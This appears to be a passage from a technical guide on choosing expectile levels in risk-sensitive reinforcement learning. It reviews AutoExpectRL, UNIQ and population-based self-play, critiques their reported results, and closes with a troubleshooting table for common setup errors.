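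*Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (Fernandes, Henriques and Mendes, 2026) compared risk measures on cryptocurrency returns, where extreme losses are common. At the 1 per cent level, prediction intervals were 11 to 51 per cent wider for quantiles than for expectiles, and 122 to 184 per cent wider for CVaR. Part of this difference arises because an expectile is less extreme than a quantile or CVaR at the same level. For a normal distribution, the 0.01-quantile equals the expectile at a level of about 0.00145. Still, the result suggests that the 0.01-expectile is practical to estimate with enough data.

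These formulas apply to estimating a fixed policy's expectile from whole episodes. They do not cover the errors of a critic that learns from its own estimates, so the designer should also repeat training several times at each level.

### Letting a bandit choose the level

A sweep requires a separate set of training runs for each level. AutoExpectRL, by Clavier and colleagues, instead chooses among levels 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 during a single run. It uses a bandit algorithm, a method that learns from experience which option performs best.

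The critic is one network with a shared body and four outputs, one for each level. The policy network has the same structure. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a level d with probability p(d) proportional to exp(w(d)), where w(d) is the level's current weight.
2. Play an episode with the policy output for that level, and store the transitions in a shared memory. During the episode, train all four outputs on stored transitions.
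3. Subtract the previous episode's return from this episode's return to get the feedback f.
4. Add 0.2 × f/p(d) to the weight of the level just used.

If all four levels start with a probability of 25 per cent and the return rises by 1, the weight of the level in use rises by 0.8 and its probability rises to 43 per cent. If the return rises by 100, the weight rises by 80, and the algorithm is practically certain to choose the same level next. Returns on simulated robots can easily differ by hundreds, so anyone who implements this formula should rescale them first.

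Clavier and colleagues tested AutoExpectRL on five robots in their normal environment. Its average return was between 0.2 and 6 per cent below that of the best fixed level, and it beat TD3 on every robot except HalfCheetah. In the tests with altered masses and friction, it had a higher worst-case return than TD3 in all 15 tasks. Its worst-case return was usually close to that of the best fixed level, but on Walker1 it was 1,990, compared with 2,770. One entry for Hopper3 must be a misprint, because the worst case is given as 2,420 and the average as 1,433, and a minimum can't exceed an average.

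The method doesn't work with domain randomisation, as Clavier and colleagues acknowledge. If the robot is heavy in one episode and light in the next, the return may rise because of the change in mass, but the bandit credits whichever level was in use. A designer could reduce this problem by testing all four levels in the same environments, or by subtracting each environment's usual return from the feedback.

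A more basic objection is that the bandit's feedback is the ordinary episode return. In the bridge example, a policy trained at 0.5 crosses the bridge and averages 7, while policies trained at 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 take the road and get 6. The bandit would learn to choose 0.5, removing the caution the designer wanted.

AutoExpectRL is therefore a reasonable way to choose a level when the aim is to raise average return by correcting the critic's overestimation. To choose a level for robustness, the bandit would need feedback that measures robustness, such as the lowest return over a fixed set of adversaries. Each update would then require several test episodes.

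### Setting the level by state

A single level may be too cautious in familiar states and too bold in rare ones. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) lets the level depend on the state. It builds on implicit Q-learning, so it uses an upper expectile. Lowering the level towards 1/2 therefore moves the estimate from the best recorded action towards the average one, not towards the worst.

UNIQ sets the level in four steps:

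1. Train three value estimates for each state at level 0.7, and measure how much they disagree.
2. On recorded transitions held out from training, measure how far the average estimate V misses its Bellman target, |r + γV(s′) − V(s)|.
3. Divide the disagreement in each state by a high quantile of these misses, which gives an uncertainty score u(s).
4. Set the level with an S-shaped curve that approaches an upper limit when u(s) is small and a lower limit when it is large. At u(s) = 1 the level is halfway between the limits.

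On nine simulated locomotion datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2 over three runs per task, compared with a published average of 81.6 for implicit Q-learning. Two methods that use more memory scored 89.7 and 92.9. In a test on four datasets with one run each, replacing the adaptive level with a fixed one lowered the average from 59.4 to 49.1. About two-thirds of that drop came from one dataset, Hopper medium-replay.

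The scores in the two tests are also hard to reconcile. On Hopper medium-replay, the full method scored 59.3 in the smaller test but averaged 101.6 over three runs in the main one. If the 59.3 came from one of those three runs, the other two must have averaged about 123, on a scale where an expert scores 100. The caption of the main results describes the UNIQ scores as "on best", which may mean the best point in each training run. If the published scores for implicit Q-learning were not selected the same way, the comparison is biased towards UNIQ.

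UNIQ still needs tuning. It has a second setting, κ, which lowers the value targets where the estimates disagree, and Upadhyay chooses it separately for each task. With κ = 1 for every task, the score on Hopper medium-replay falls to 13.7. The calibration divides every state's disagreement by the same number, which makes tasks comparable but does not guarantee that the uncertainty score is right in any particular state. In a random environment, the misses in step 2 are large even where the data are plentiful, which lowers every uncertainty score and makes the method less cautious.

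The idea could also apply to lower expectiles. The robustness theorem for the nested expectile treats each state and action separately, so it also holds if each state has its own fixed level. A designer could then use a lower level only in states where the harmful reply is rare in the data. None of the papers covered here tests this.

### A population with different levels

In *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) train policies for two-player games by self-play, in which a policy learns against copies of itself. Such a policy may do badly against opponents with other styles, so they train a population of policies with different expectile levels.

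Each member learns with risk-sensitive PPO, a modified version of PPO, which is a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Risk-sensitive PPO changes the error r + γV(s′) − V(s) before the policy and critic use it. At level 0.1, it divides positive errors by 9 and leaves negative errors unchanged. At levels above 1/2, it shrinks negative errors instead. PPO normally combines the errors of many steps in a simple sum, but this doesn't work when positive and negative errors have different weights, so the program has to keep a table of intermediate values, and the multi-step estimates have some extra bias. Training in one game took 10 hours instead of 7, according to the appendix of *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*.

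Jiang and colleagues first tried nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, in a small grid world. The policy earns 1 for reaching a flag within 25 steps and loses 1 for each step in water, and half the time a wind pushes it in a random direction. Three routes emerged:

- at levels 0.2 to 0.4, the longest route, away from the water
- at levels 0.5 to 0.7, a middle route
- at levels 0.8 and 0.9, the shortest route, along the water

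At level 0.1, the policy did not always reach the flag. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, but poor exploration could also explain it. Their critic applies the expectile to the policy's random actions as well as to the wind. Luo and Delage avoid applying it to the actions because doing so may discourage exploration.

For the games, the population has five members, with starting levels of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. They play against randomly chosen current and past members. The program rates them by wins and losses with the Elo system from chess. A member whose rating falls too low copies a stronger member's network and level, then changes the level by a random amount of up to 0.2. After training, the researchers keep the member with the highest rating.

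They tested this in a volleyball game and in a wrestling match between two simulated ants. The levels produced visibly different styles. In wrestling, a policy trained at level 0.3 crouched and defended, while a policy trained at 0.7 kept attacking. The table shows how often the population's best member beat policies from other methods.

| Opponent's training | Volleyball | Wrestling |
|---|---|---|
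| Ordinary self-play | 64% | 67% |
| Population without different levels | 56% | 63% |
| DvD, which rewards differences between members | 48% | 54% |
| PSRO, a method from game theory | 53% | 53% |

Each figure comes from 200 games, so its standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. The results against ordinary self-play and the 63 per cent in wrestling are clear. The results against DvD and PSRO are too close to 50 per cent to show a difference. The researchers kept only the best of three training runs for each method, so the table does not show how much the results vary between runs.

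Selecting levels by wins against the population's own members again measures a kind of average performance, so it does not replace a worst-case test. But the members could serve as useful test adversaries for other policies because they attack in different ways. They might also supply harmful replies missing from a dataset.

### Symptoms, causes and checks

Strange results at a given level often come from a mistake in the setup rather than from the level itself. One such mistake, familiar from ARDT, is to apply an upper expectile to targets that also vary by chance. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) proves convergence to the optimal policy for upper expectiles of multi-step returns, but only for deterministic transitions. According to the paper, a small amount of randomness should do little harm, especially early in training, when most differences between returns come from the actions.

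| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's values rise as the level falls, or the policy takes more risks | Wrong sign in the loss, or a level meant for costs | Run the training code on a reward of 0 or 10 with equal odds; at level 0.1 the answer should be 1 |
| The level has no effect, or the policy fails against a stronger adversary | Too little coverage, or all levels on the same side of the switching level | Count the harmful reply after the relevant action, then calculate the switching level |
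| At low levels, the policy stands still, ends episodes early or never reaches the goal | Stalled exploration, or correct but excessive caution | Train all levels on the same data, and check whether the expectile covers the policy's own random actions |
| Predicted values exceed the returns that the policy gets, more so as an upper level approaches 1 | Chance treated as choice | Compare predictions with average returns after the same action; average over next states before applying the upper expectile |
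| Caution grows with longer episodes or shorter time steps | Compounding over steps | Compare the nested value with the expectile of whole-episode returns, and try levels closer to 1/2 |
| Results at a low level differ widely between runs | Too few harmful events in the sample | Count the harmful events in each batch, and repeat with more data |
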